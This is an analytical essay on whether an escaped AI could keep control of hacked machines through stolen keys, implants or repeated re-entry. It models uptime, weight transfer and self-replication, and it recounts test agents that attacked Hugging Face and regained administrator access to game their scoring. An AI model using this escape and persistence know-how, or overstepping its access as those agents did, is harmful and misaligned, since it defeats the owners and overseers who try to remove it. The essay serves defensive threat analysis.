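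Some flaws survive because people misjudge them. Silcock (2026) recounts in *Is this the new cyber normal?* that a 2024 audit had already found one of the two PHP flaws. The maintainers had more pressing concerns and couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could work out how to exploit the flaw until researchers did so with AI two years later. Other projects presumably also have lists of problems that once seemed theoretical, and some of those lists are public.

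An incomplete fix can leave a system vulnerable when its owner believes it is safe. In October 2026, the volunteers behind the operating system Alpine Linux rebuilt their GitLab server after someone tried to exploit it. According to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026), they found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was in Ruby, the programming language much of GitLab is written in, and their copy of Ruby was still unpatched. Rebuilding the server with the same version of Ruby would have left it vulnerable.

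For devices that no longer get updates, r is zero. Nobody adds new code to them, so the number of flaws stays the same. But attackers learn about more of those flaws every year, and better models can presumably find the rest. Progress in finding flaws therefore helps only the attacker until the owner unplugs the device. Such machines can support the weak form of the claim as long as there are enough of them.

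Finally, owners create weaknesses when they reuse a password, give a program too many rights or expose an administration page to the internet. Software makers can't patch these mistakes, and a proof about the software doesn't cover them. Every new server is another chance to make them. AI could help owners look for them, which is easier than looking for unknown flaws because most of the mistakes are familiar. But each owner has to search separately and repeat the search after every change, whereas an attacker can run one search across the whole internet.

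## What stolen keys and implants offer that re-entry does not

Even an attacker with a steady supply of vulnerabilities may have easier ways to come back than a new break-in. It can control a system after a cleanup because an implant survived, a stolen key or password still works, or it has exploited a vulnerability again.

| | Surviving implant | Retained access | New exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
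| Cost of each return | Almost nothing, once the attacker has built and placed it | Almost nothing | A flaw that still works, and perhaps its secrecy |
| Speed | No gap at all | Seconds to minutes | Minutes if the exploit is ready, much longer if the attacker must first find a flaw |
| Noise | Little while it is dormant, but investigators have something to find | Little, because it resembles normal use | An attack that an alert owner may record |
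| Certainty | High, if the cleanup misses it | High, until the owner replaces the credentials | Depends on what the owner has patched or closed |
| What removes it | A successful search, a clean rebuild or sometimes new hardware | New keys and passwords, and an end to open sessions | A patch for that flaw, or taking the service off the internet |

Re-entry takes more resources than using stolen keys or implants, and is less certain to work. Its advantage is that it can still work after owners replace every key and rebuild every machine. They can do both without knowing how the attacker got in, but they can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported.

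### Keys taken from SharePoint servers

In July 2025, attackers broke into many organizations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Rapid7 reports more than 400 confirmed compromised servers in five days, with over 8,000 still exposed to the internet.

A SharePoint server has a *machine key*, a secret it uses to check that data returned by a visitor's browser is genuine. An attacker with a copy of this key can make the server trust harmful data and run commands. Most of the exploits that Zdrnja (2025) analyzed for the SANS Internet Storm Center simply revealed the key to the attacker.

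Microsoft's patch fixed the vulnerability that had let the attackers reach the key, but it didn't change the key. In CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks*, Nick Hyatt of GuidePoint Security explains that an attacker with the key can still access a patched server until the owner changes the key. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) therefore lists replacing the machine keys as well as installing the security updates.

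The order of the steps matters. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) tells owners to change the keys, install the patch, change the keys again and restart the web server. The second change presumably invalidates any new keys stolen before the patch was installed. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Remediation Guide for a Compromised SharePoint Environment related to CVE-2025-53770 and CVE-2025-53771* says that even a rebuilt server needs new keys, probably because restoring a backup can bring back the old ones.

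A year later, attackers were stealing SharePoint keys again through new flaws. CISA (2026) warned owners to look for key-stealing programs before changing the keys, since these could steal the new ones too. An implant that survives a cleanup can thus restore access that the owner has just removed.

According to it-daily's *Machine Key Theft*, the security company watchTowr found public exploit code for one of the SharePoint flaws on July 20, 2026, and saw attacks on its decoys within hours. Although attackers had a fast exploit for this flaw, those using it also stole machine keys. Microsoft had already released a fix, so the exploit would stop working on each server once its owner updated, but a stolen key could keep working after the update.

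One criminal group, which breaks into companies and sells the access to others, has used such keys as its main way in. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked it to attacks on around a dozen organizations from October 2024. In most of these attacks, the group used keys that had already leaked. It ran its commands in the server's memory and later deleted the tools it had saved to disk. It had to exploit the server again for each command, which resembles re-entry, but a software patch alone wouldn't have stopped it. Unit 42 says that such access usually ends only when the owner generates new keys or retires the server.

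### Sessions that outlived a patch

Citrix Bleed, a flaw from 2023, exposed login sessions on NetScaler devices, which many companies use to let employees connect remotely. A *session* is the device's record that a user has already logged in. An attacker who copies the session data can act as that user without a password or a second login step.

Citrix published the flaw and a fix on October 10, 2023. Mandiant's *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023) dates the first attacks to late August and warns that sessions could stay open after the update. In Dark Reading's *Critical Citrix Bug Exploited as a Zero-Day, 'Patching Is Not Enough'*, Mandiant's technology chief Charles Carmakal says stolen sessions would work until someone ended them. Mandiant had found no record of the theft in the devices' logs, so an owner couldn't identify the stolen sessions and had to end them all. Mandiant also advised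 owners to consider changing the passwords of everyone who connected through a vulnerable device.

Ending all sessions takes a few commands and forces users to log in again, which is much less trouble than searching for a hidden implant. But owners have to know to do it. Field Effect's *Citrix NetScaler users urged to kill user sessions to stop the bleed* (2023) reports that Citrix was still urging customers to end old sessions six weeks after the fix. When Citrix fixed new NetScaler flaws in 2026, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, repeated the instruction. Logging out of a cloud service may not protect a user either, because Mandiant finds that stolen tokens often remain valid afterwards.

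None of these sources measures how many victims skipped the step. The closest figures come from GitGuardian, which searches public code for passwords and keys that programmers have published by mistake. Of the working secrets it found in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. For those it found in 2025, the share was 77%. If owners treat both groups alike, they replace nearly a quarter of exposed secrets early on and then only about 6% of the remainder each year. GitGuardian says that companies leave old secrets in place because replacing them might interrupt services.

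An owner who has just had a break-in should do better than GitGuardian's companies, many of which may never have noticed the leak. Still, an attacker who collects credentials from hundreds of victims, as the PaperCut attacker did, can expect some of the credentials to work long after the patch.

### Barracuda: the patch worked and the spies stayed

In May 2023 the security company Barracuda discovered that spies had been exploiting a zero-day in its email gateways, which filter an organization's mail. In *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability (CVE-2023-2868) Exploited Globally by Aggressive and Skilled Actor*, Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) traced the attacks back to October 2022 and concluded with high confidence that the spies worked for China. Almost a third of the affected organizations were government agencies.

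Barracuda spotted the group on May 19 and began releasing patches within two days. The group altered its malware almost at once, and from May 22 to 24 it moved quickly against victims in at least 16 countries. Rapid7 (2023) reports that by June 6 Barracuda was telling customers to replace every affected device, whatever patches they had installed.

Mandiant and Barracuda found no gateway that the group had newly compromised through the flaw since the May 20 patch, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*. The FBI called the patches ineffective, but this finding suggests that the patch stopped re-entry through that flaw and that the group stayed on some devices because of what it had installed there.

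The group installed durable backdoors on only a small share of the gateways it compromised. It had compromised about 5% of all gateways, and it put a backdoor called SKIPJACK on about 5.8% of those, or roughly three in every thousand gateways overall, mainly at government and technology organizations. It put another, DEPTHCHARGE, on 2.64% of the compromised devices after Barracuda had recommended replacing them. The group's activity peaked in early June, when it was trying to keep its access to particular victims.

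The group could have returned to patched gateways without an implant if it had used a second exploit, but it either had no such exploit or didn't want to risk it. This is the clearest case against the idea that re-entry can replace implants, because re-entry failed for a capable attacker on the targets it valued most.

### Faster exploits and longer stays

Professional spies were still using implants in 2025, which suggests that fast exploits had not made them unnecessary. Kutscher reports that espionage groups were optimizing for "extreme persistence" on network devices in the same year that attackers, on average, exploited flaws a week before the patch. UNC5221 had two zero-days for one VPN product and still installed malware, according to Help Net Security.

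Mandiant reports a median stay of 122 days before discovery for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false names. The IT workers get their access from an employer, so we can learn little about implants from their cases. Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM implant lasted an average of 393 days before discovery.

These figures measure how long intruders stayed hidden, not whether their implants could survive a cleanup. Mandiant also says that intruders who stay for more than a year often rely more on legitimate credentials than on custom malware, so retained access accounts for some of these long stays.

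Attacks on Cisco firewalls provide better evidence of durability. In September 2025 Cisco patched two flaws that an attack group had used to get in. National Law Review's *CISA Warning* (2026) reports that the group's implant, Firestarter, kept its access through patches and reboots. CyberScoop reports that CISA found suspicious connections involving a firewall at one federal agency, then ordered all civilian agencies to check theirs.

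Attackers left a more modest change on Fortinet network devices. It only let them read files, including the full configuration, but Fortinet's patches for the original flaws didn't remove it, according to CERT.at (2025), Austria's national response team. The Hacker News (2025) reports 16,620 affected devices. It also quotes Harris of watchTowr, who has repeatedly seen attackers exploit a system quickly and then install backdoors meant to survive patching, upgrades and factory resets. These attackers evidently expect to lose the exploit soon and prepare for that while it still works.

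### Which reasons would remain with cheap exploits

Spies may keep using implants because secrecy matters more to them than speed. If each break-in gave an attacker 17 days of access, covering 393 days would take about 23 break-ins. If each had a 1% chance of leading investigators to the flaw it used, the chance that at least one would do so is about 21%. Losing the flaw would matter less if exploits were easy to replace, but the victim would still know that it is a target. An AI that depends on nobody looking for it would therefore have the same reason to stay quiet, though most of that reason would disappear once owners were openly fighting it for control of their machines.

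Continuous access also lets an attacker collect data that it couldn't recover by returning later. Kutscher notes that intruders on network devices can read passwords and other data as they pass through. An attacker who is shut out half the time misses half of that traffic, even if every return succeeds. Missing it matters much less to an AI that breaks in only for computing power.

Scarcity of good exploits probably explains the Barracuda case best, and it is the reason that AI could weaken most. But the attackers who targeted SharePoint in July 2026 could get an exploit free from the internet, and it still didn't give them a lasting supply, because it worked only against owners who hadn't updated. Scarcity would stop mattering only if an AI could also find a new flaw in a chosen system whenever it needed one, and nobody has shown that it can do this reliably.

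Habit seems the weakest explanation for why attackers use stolen keys and implants. The Barracuda group rewrote its tools within days and chose carefully where to use them, which looks more like planning than routine. Criminals who sell access also have a practical reason to leave an account or a backdoor behind, because a buyer can use it without seeing the seller's exploit. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI working for itself, which wouldn't need to sell anything.

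### Combining the routes

Attackers often prepare several ways back. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *SharpViewStateKing* describes an intruder who, in December 2025, sent fresh code to a web server for every command, with 67 different modules in the first half hour. The intruder also created an administrator account, set up VPN access and used stolen credentials to move to other machines, even though this method seemed to leave little need for a lasting foothold.

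The earlier model in which one failed return is final shows roughly how much such extras help. Suppose stolen credentials still work after 30% of cleanups and an implant survives 20%, independently of each other and of whether a new exploit succeeds. Holds last 17 days, as before.

| Ways back | Total control if new exploits work 40% of the time | Total control if they work 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
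| New exploit only | 28 days | 170 days |
| New exploit and credentials | 40 days | 243 days |
| New exploit, credentials and implant | 51 days | 304 days |

Stolen keys and implants remain useful here even when the attacker has better exploits. The attacker loses access only when every route fails at once, so a backup adds more days of control when the exploits are good than when they are poor. This assumes that the routes fail independently, which is generous to the attacker, since an owner careful enough to find an implant will probably replace the keys as well.

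An implant also gives investigators something to find, which may shorten the holds. The table doesn't include this effect. In this model, an implant helps the attacker only if its chance of surviving a cleanup is greater than the fraction by which it shortens the average hold. For example, an implant that survives one cleanup in five is worth adding if it shortens the average hold by less than a fifth, or about three and a half days. The quality of the attacker's exploits doesn't affect this rule.

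The rule would favor implants on network devices, which are hard to inspect, and count against them on closely watched servers. That fits Mandiant's observation about where spies put their most persistent malware.

If the attacker can instead keep trying until it gets back in, implants matter much less. An attacker that holds the machine for 17 days at a time, with four-hour gaps in between, controls it 99.0% of the time without an implant. Adding one that survives a fifth of cleanups raises this to 99.2% at best. Implants would hardly be worth the trouble for an attacker with a safe base and an endless supply of exploits.

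A rational attacker without that guarantee would combine the routes. It would copy keys and passwords almost everywhere, because copying them takes little effort and leaves no code on the machine for a search to find. It would save durable implants for systems that it can't replace and that their owners can't easily inspect. On interchangeable servers it could skip implants, as some botnet operators already do, and still take the keys in case the next patch closes its way in. Owners facing such an attacker would have to patch and replace every exposed key in the same cleanup, even if they found no implant.

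## What an AI must keep in order to come back

When a company throws human intruders out of its network, the intruders lose some machines and some work. They still have their own computers, their notes and each other, so they can start again the next day. An escaped AI may have only the machines it has seized, in which case each cleanup removes part of the AI itself as well as part of what it has taken.

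### The surviving base

To come back, the AI needs a base outside the cleaned machines. The base must have a copy of the model's *weights* (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), hardware that can run the model, and a connection to the targets. Exploits, passwords and notes about earlier break-ins save a lot of time, but a capable model could replace most of them.

Weights on a disk do nothing until something runs them. Defenders can't erase an open-weight model, since anyone can download it again, but after a complete cleanup a person would have to start it. A developer's secret model is gone for good if defenders delete every escaped copy.

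Re-entry can replace persistence on any single machine because the AI can break back in from the others, but it must always hold at least one machine to break in from. The earlier example with ten machines ignored this, since it let the attacker launch break-ins even while it held none of them. Suppose instead that an AI holds each machine for four hours on average and takes four hours on average to win it back, at random and independently on each machine. With ten machines, it will lose all of them at once after about 20 days on average, and then it can't get back in. With 20 machines, this takes about 25 years on average.

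A few dozen machines, each held only half the time, can form a nearly permanent base if the losses are independent, because the AI will almost always hold at least one of them. An AI could also keep its base outside the machines it breaks into, by renting servers with stolen money or finding a human accomplice. The KV-botnet's operators similarly kept their control servers separate from the routers. But a provider can switch off a rented server.

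### Whether models can copy themselves

An AI can maintain a base only if it can set up working copies of itself on new machines. The first evaluations tested the skills for this separately. *RepliBench*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, running them elsewhere and staying there. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. AISI found that success on simplified self-replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. No model tried to replicate spontaneously in its tests.

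In May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, combined the break-in and the copying in one test. This is the Palisade Research experiment behind the simulation of 13,000 copies. An agent received a single prompt and had to break into a second machine, then set up a working model there without human help. The second machine ran a website with one easy flaw and no defenses. These are some of the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused:

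| Model running the agent | Runs | Full control of the machine | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |

Breaking into a machine was often easier than getting a model running on it. Opus 4.5 took over the machine every time but usually failed to get the model it installed there to respond. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, mostly solved that problem. The Claude models couldn't copy themselves, because their weights stay with Anthropic, so they installed the open-weight model Qwen. An AI that did this after an escape would leave a weaker model in its place.

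The Qwen models copied their own weights, and the copies could continue the attack. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen model, only 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third produced a working copy. Those rates could be enough for an attacker that can retry, though each failure gives the owner another chance to notice the attack.

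The researchers think the main obstacle outside the lab would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with enough GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Their worm used an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each target. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes fifteen week-long tests on an isolated network of 33 machines, in which the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model was trained.

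This network was vulnerable by design, and the researchers did not try to hide the worm. Both experiments measured how an AI spreads to new machines, not how often it could retake a machine after an owner had cleaned and patched it.

### The cost of setting up again

The minimum time to move a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so moving it at 1 gigabit per second takes at least 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

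| Size of the model | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 gigabytes (the larger Qwen model) | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

Installing and starting the model adds to this. In Palisade's tests, a complete copy took 30 to 60 minutes.

How much the delay matters depends on how long the attacker holds the machine. With four-hour holds and four-hour gaps, an attacker that has to move a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second can run the model at most 22% of the time, although it controls the machine 50% of the time. At 100 megabits per second, it loses the machine before the transfer finishes. With 17-day holds, it can run the model 94% of the time even at the slower speed.

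Recovery from a single surviving copy is slower. If every copy keeps sending out new ones, one at a time, the number doubles each round and reaches about 1,000 after ten rounds. For a terabyte model, ten rounds take at least 22 hours at 1 gigabit per second and nine days at 100 megabits, even if break-ins take no time. The attacker also has to find machines that can run the model. A terabyte of weights fills the memory of at least 13 of the 80-gigabyte GPUs that Palisade used, so hardly any ordinary office servers would be able to run it.

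The attacker also loses whatever work it hasn't saved elsewhere. If it saves its progress every hour, it loses half an hour's work on average with each removal. That is an eighth of a four-hour hold but almost nothing in a 17-day one. Saving more often reduces the loss but creates more traffic.

A terabyte arriving at a small company's server should stand out to defenders, and so should GPUs that suddenly run at full load. But Air and colleagues point out that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, which are also the most likely to have suitable hardware. A large population would be harder to hide, because an AI that had to replace 1,000 machines a day would send a petabyte a day, or about 93 gigabits per second around the clock.

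### A small agent with its model elsewhere

An attacker can avoid most of these drawbacks by leaving the model where it is and installing only a small program on each seized machine. The program sends what it finds to the model and carries out the model's instructions. Setting this up takes seconds, and a cleanup destroys hardly any work.

But the attacker now depends on the computer where the model runs and on the connection to it. If a commercial provider runs the model, the provider can refuse requests, slow them down or close the account, and it may have records of what the agent did. A stolen account works only until somebody notices the bill or the activity. An escaped AI that calls another company's model also loses whatever abilities made it better than that model.

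Guan and colleagues avoided relying on an AI provider by having the worm run its model on captured machines with GPUs, which could also run it for copies on weaker machines. Since the worm uses stolen computing power, each further infection costs the attacker nothing, and no AI company can shut it off. But defenders then gain the most by cleaning the machines with GPUs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that separating networks, revoking credentials, isolating machines and patching still block such a worm's routes.

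### Losing machines slows the next return

The earlier models treated the time needed to find a flaw as fixed. An AI that runs on stolen machines has to search with those machines, so each one it loses also slows the search.

Let W be the number of machine-days it takes to find one usable flaw, K the number of machines the AI can capture with that flaw before owners close it, and D the number of days it holds each machine. During its hold, one machine does D/W of the work for a new flaw. It therefore brings in this many new machines:

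K × D / W

The number of captured machines grows if each one brings in more than one other, on average, before it is cleaned up, and shrinks if each brings in fewer. This works like the epidemic threshold, except that captured machines contribute computing power instead of infecting others directly. Suppose a flaw takes 1,000 machine-days to find and opens 200 machines. The threshold is then a cleanup time of five days. If the AI holds each machine for 10 days, each brings in two others. If it holds them for four days, each brings in only 0.8, so the AI loses machines faster than it gains them, even though it keeps finding new flaws.

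The 1,000 machine-days are a reasonable guess. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, enough to rent one A100, an older GPU, for about 400 to 800 days at the prices Air and colleagues give. But the best-known flaw from that search only crashes the machine, so W could be higher for a flaw that gives control. Better models would presumably lower W. Public exploits and patches lower it much further, because somebody else has already done the searching.

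For a particular target, K is 1. An AI that used 1,000 machine-days to get back into one server would need to hold it for almost three years to recover the computing power. It might still search for a way in because the server matters for other reasons, but the computing power would have to come from other machines. Cleaning up interchangeable machines therefore also protects particular ones.

### One at a time or all at once

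This feedback is the main argument for a coordinated cleanup. Suppose, as before, that an AI holds 1,000 machines and needs 1,000 machine-days to find a new flaw. The table shows how much searching the AI can still do while it loses those machines, assuming it captures no new ones.

| Cleanup | Machine-days left for searching | Flaws it can expect to find | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
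| Owners clean the machines evenly over 20 days | 10,000 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 90% on the first day, the rest over 20 days | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 99% on the first day, the rest over 20 days | 100 | 0.1 | 10% |

In the first case, the owners clean every machine, but the AI has time to find about ten new ways in. In practice, it would use the first one to capture more machines, so the cleanup would never finish.

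An AI with a stock of unused exploits doesn't have to search for new ones, so a single surviving copy could start retaking machines immediately. Defenders would then have to clean every machine that can run the model. If 1,000 machines can run it and defenders have a 1% chance of missing each one, they will almost certainly miss some. If only 20 of the 1,000 can run it, they have an 82% chance of cleaning all 20. Defenders with limited time should therefore look first for the machines that can run the model.

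A simultaneous cleanup is hard to coordinate. Defenders need a nearly complete list of hacked machines, and the AI may be adding to it every hour. The machines belong to owners in many countries, and a court order in one country doesn't bind owners in another. Some owners won't answer, and others, such as hospitals and ports, can't take their systems down on the chosen day. Everyone has to close the way in at the same time, or the AI will break back into the cleaned machines. The more people who know the date, the more likely the AI is to find out, perhaps from the email of an owner it has hacked. Volt Typhoon's operators needed about two days to react when the FBI began cleaning the routers they had hacked, but an AI might react within minutes.

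Even a single company can struggle to find every copy on its own computers. OpenAI began stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face attack on July 19, 2026. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the model family mainly responsible. On July 29, the company found and shut down another, little-used version. There is no sign that this version was hiding or attacking anyone. The shutdown took ten days even though OpenAI owned the machines, had the legal right to switch them off and wanted to.

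### After Hugging Face cut the agents off

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best public case of AI agents losing access to a real company's systems. On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in hacking tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

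The agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a base outside both OpenAI and Hugging Face. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's description of it as the "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". The models kept running at OpenAI, so without this base the agents would have lost a route and some files but would still have been able to think.

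On July 11, agents ran their first commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator access across several groups of servers. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they also set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines, so they didn't rely on re-entry alone. The last recorded action came on July 13, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

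The public record shows no return to Hugging Face after that. Hugging Face had replaced stolen credentials as part of its cleanup. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to help revoke the stolen credentials OpenAI had found, but Hugging Face had already revoked them.

This is weak evidence about whether the agents could have returned. Many of their runs had ended on July 12, before the cutoff, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues couldn't determine. The agents had also reached five datasets that seemed to contain challenges and solutions from the tests, so they had less reason to come back. The investigation covers only events up to July 13, so it might have missed a failed attempt in the following days.

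Attack code and access keys that the agents left on other people's websites outlasted the cleanup. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that outside researchers recovered from public web links in September. The material included Hugging Face access keys and had been online for over two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used services of this kind, but didn't know about this collection. The keys no longer worked because the company had revoked them in July. If it had only rebuilt its servers, anyone who found the links, including another AI, could have used the keys.

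On July 13, agents stole a key from OpenAI's package server and could use it to create administrator credentials. On July 19, agents running a different model found a copy of that key, and code for using it, in storage that anyone on the server could read. They made themselves administrators again. OpenAI says the agents didn't need an implant because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted.

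The attackers still had access, so this wasn't re-entry, and OpenAI hadn't yet discovered the theft, so there had been no cleanup. But it shows that different agents can resume an attack. The attack could continue after the first agents' runs ended because those agents had left their tools and keys where others could find them.

The cleanup that followed was much broader than the one in early July. Within hours, OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They also stopped the tests and blocked new ones. Later they removed the package server from the research environment. OpenAI reports no further break-in after this, which is unsurprising because the agents had lost their target, their notes and the computers they ran on.

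### Which goals can bear an interruption

How much an AI must keep also depends on what it wants the machines for.

| Goal | Control it needs | What an interruption does |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power from interchangeable machines | Enough machines at any one time | Costs some work and setup time |
| Data that it can copy once | One hold, long enough for the transfer | Nothing, once the copy is complete |
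| Lasting control of a particular power grid or factory | The same systems, almost without a break | Gives the operators a chance to take over |
| Damage that needs a single entry | Minutes or hours, at the right moment | Nothing, once the damage is done |

**Computing power** can be interrupted with little harm if the work divides into small, separate pieces. When an AI searches many programs for flaws, for example, losing one machine delays only that machine's piece. Training a large model is more fragile because thousands of chips may have to work in step. If an AI trained on 1,000 separate machines and held each for 17 days on average, it would lose one about every 24 minutes. It would need spare machines and frequent saves to make any progress. Breaking back in could replace the lost machines, but the training might still spend most of its time restarting.

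**Copying data** often takes less time than breaking in. One private file that agents took in the Hugging Face attack was 731 megabytes, which takes about six seconds to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. The owner can make stolen passwords useless by changing them, but can't take back a stolen design or private message. An AI that also wants next month's messages has to stay in the system or return.

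**Lasting control** of a power grid or a factory is the hardest goal for an attacker that relies on re-entry. Even an attacker with control 99% of the time is locked out for about three and a half days a year, and the operators may need only one such gap to disconnect the control computers and run the equipment by hand. After that, even a perfect exploit has nothing to connect to. The attacker would have to return after every cleanup before the operators could make the switch, which might take minutes at a well-prepared plant and days at one that has never practiced. An implant deep in the equipment avoids the gap if nobody finds it, but operators can defeat that too by switching to manual control.

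**Damage from a single entry**, such as wiping a company's records or wrecking a machine, requires neither an implant nor a second break-in. An attacker might still plant something in advance so it can choose when to strike. A stock of exploits could serve the same purpose without leaving anything for the owner to find. If an attacker has three unused exploits, each with an even chance of still working when needed, at least one will work 88% of the time. Cleaning up quickly doesn't help, because the harm comes before the cleanup. Owners can limit the harm with backups that the attacker can't reach and physical safety devices that software can't override.
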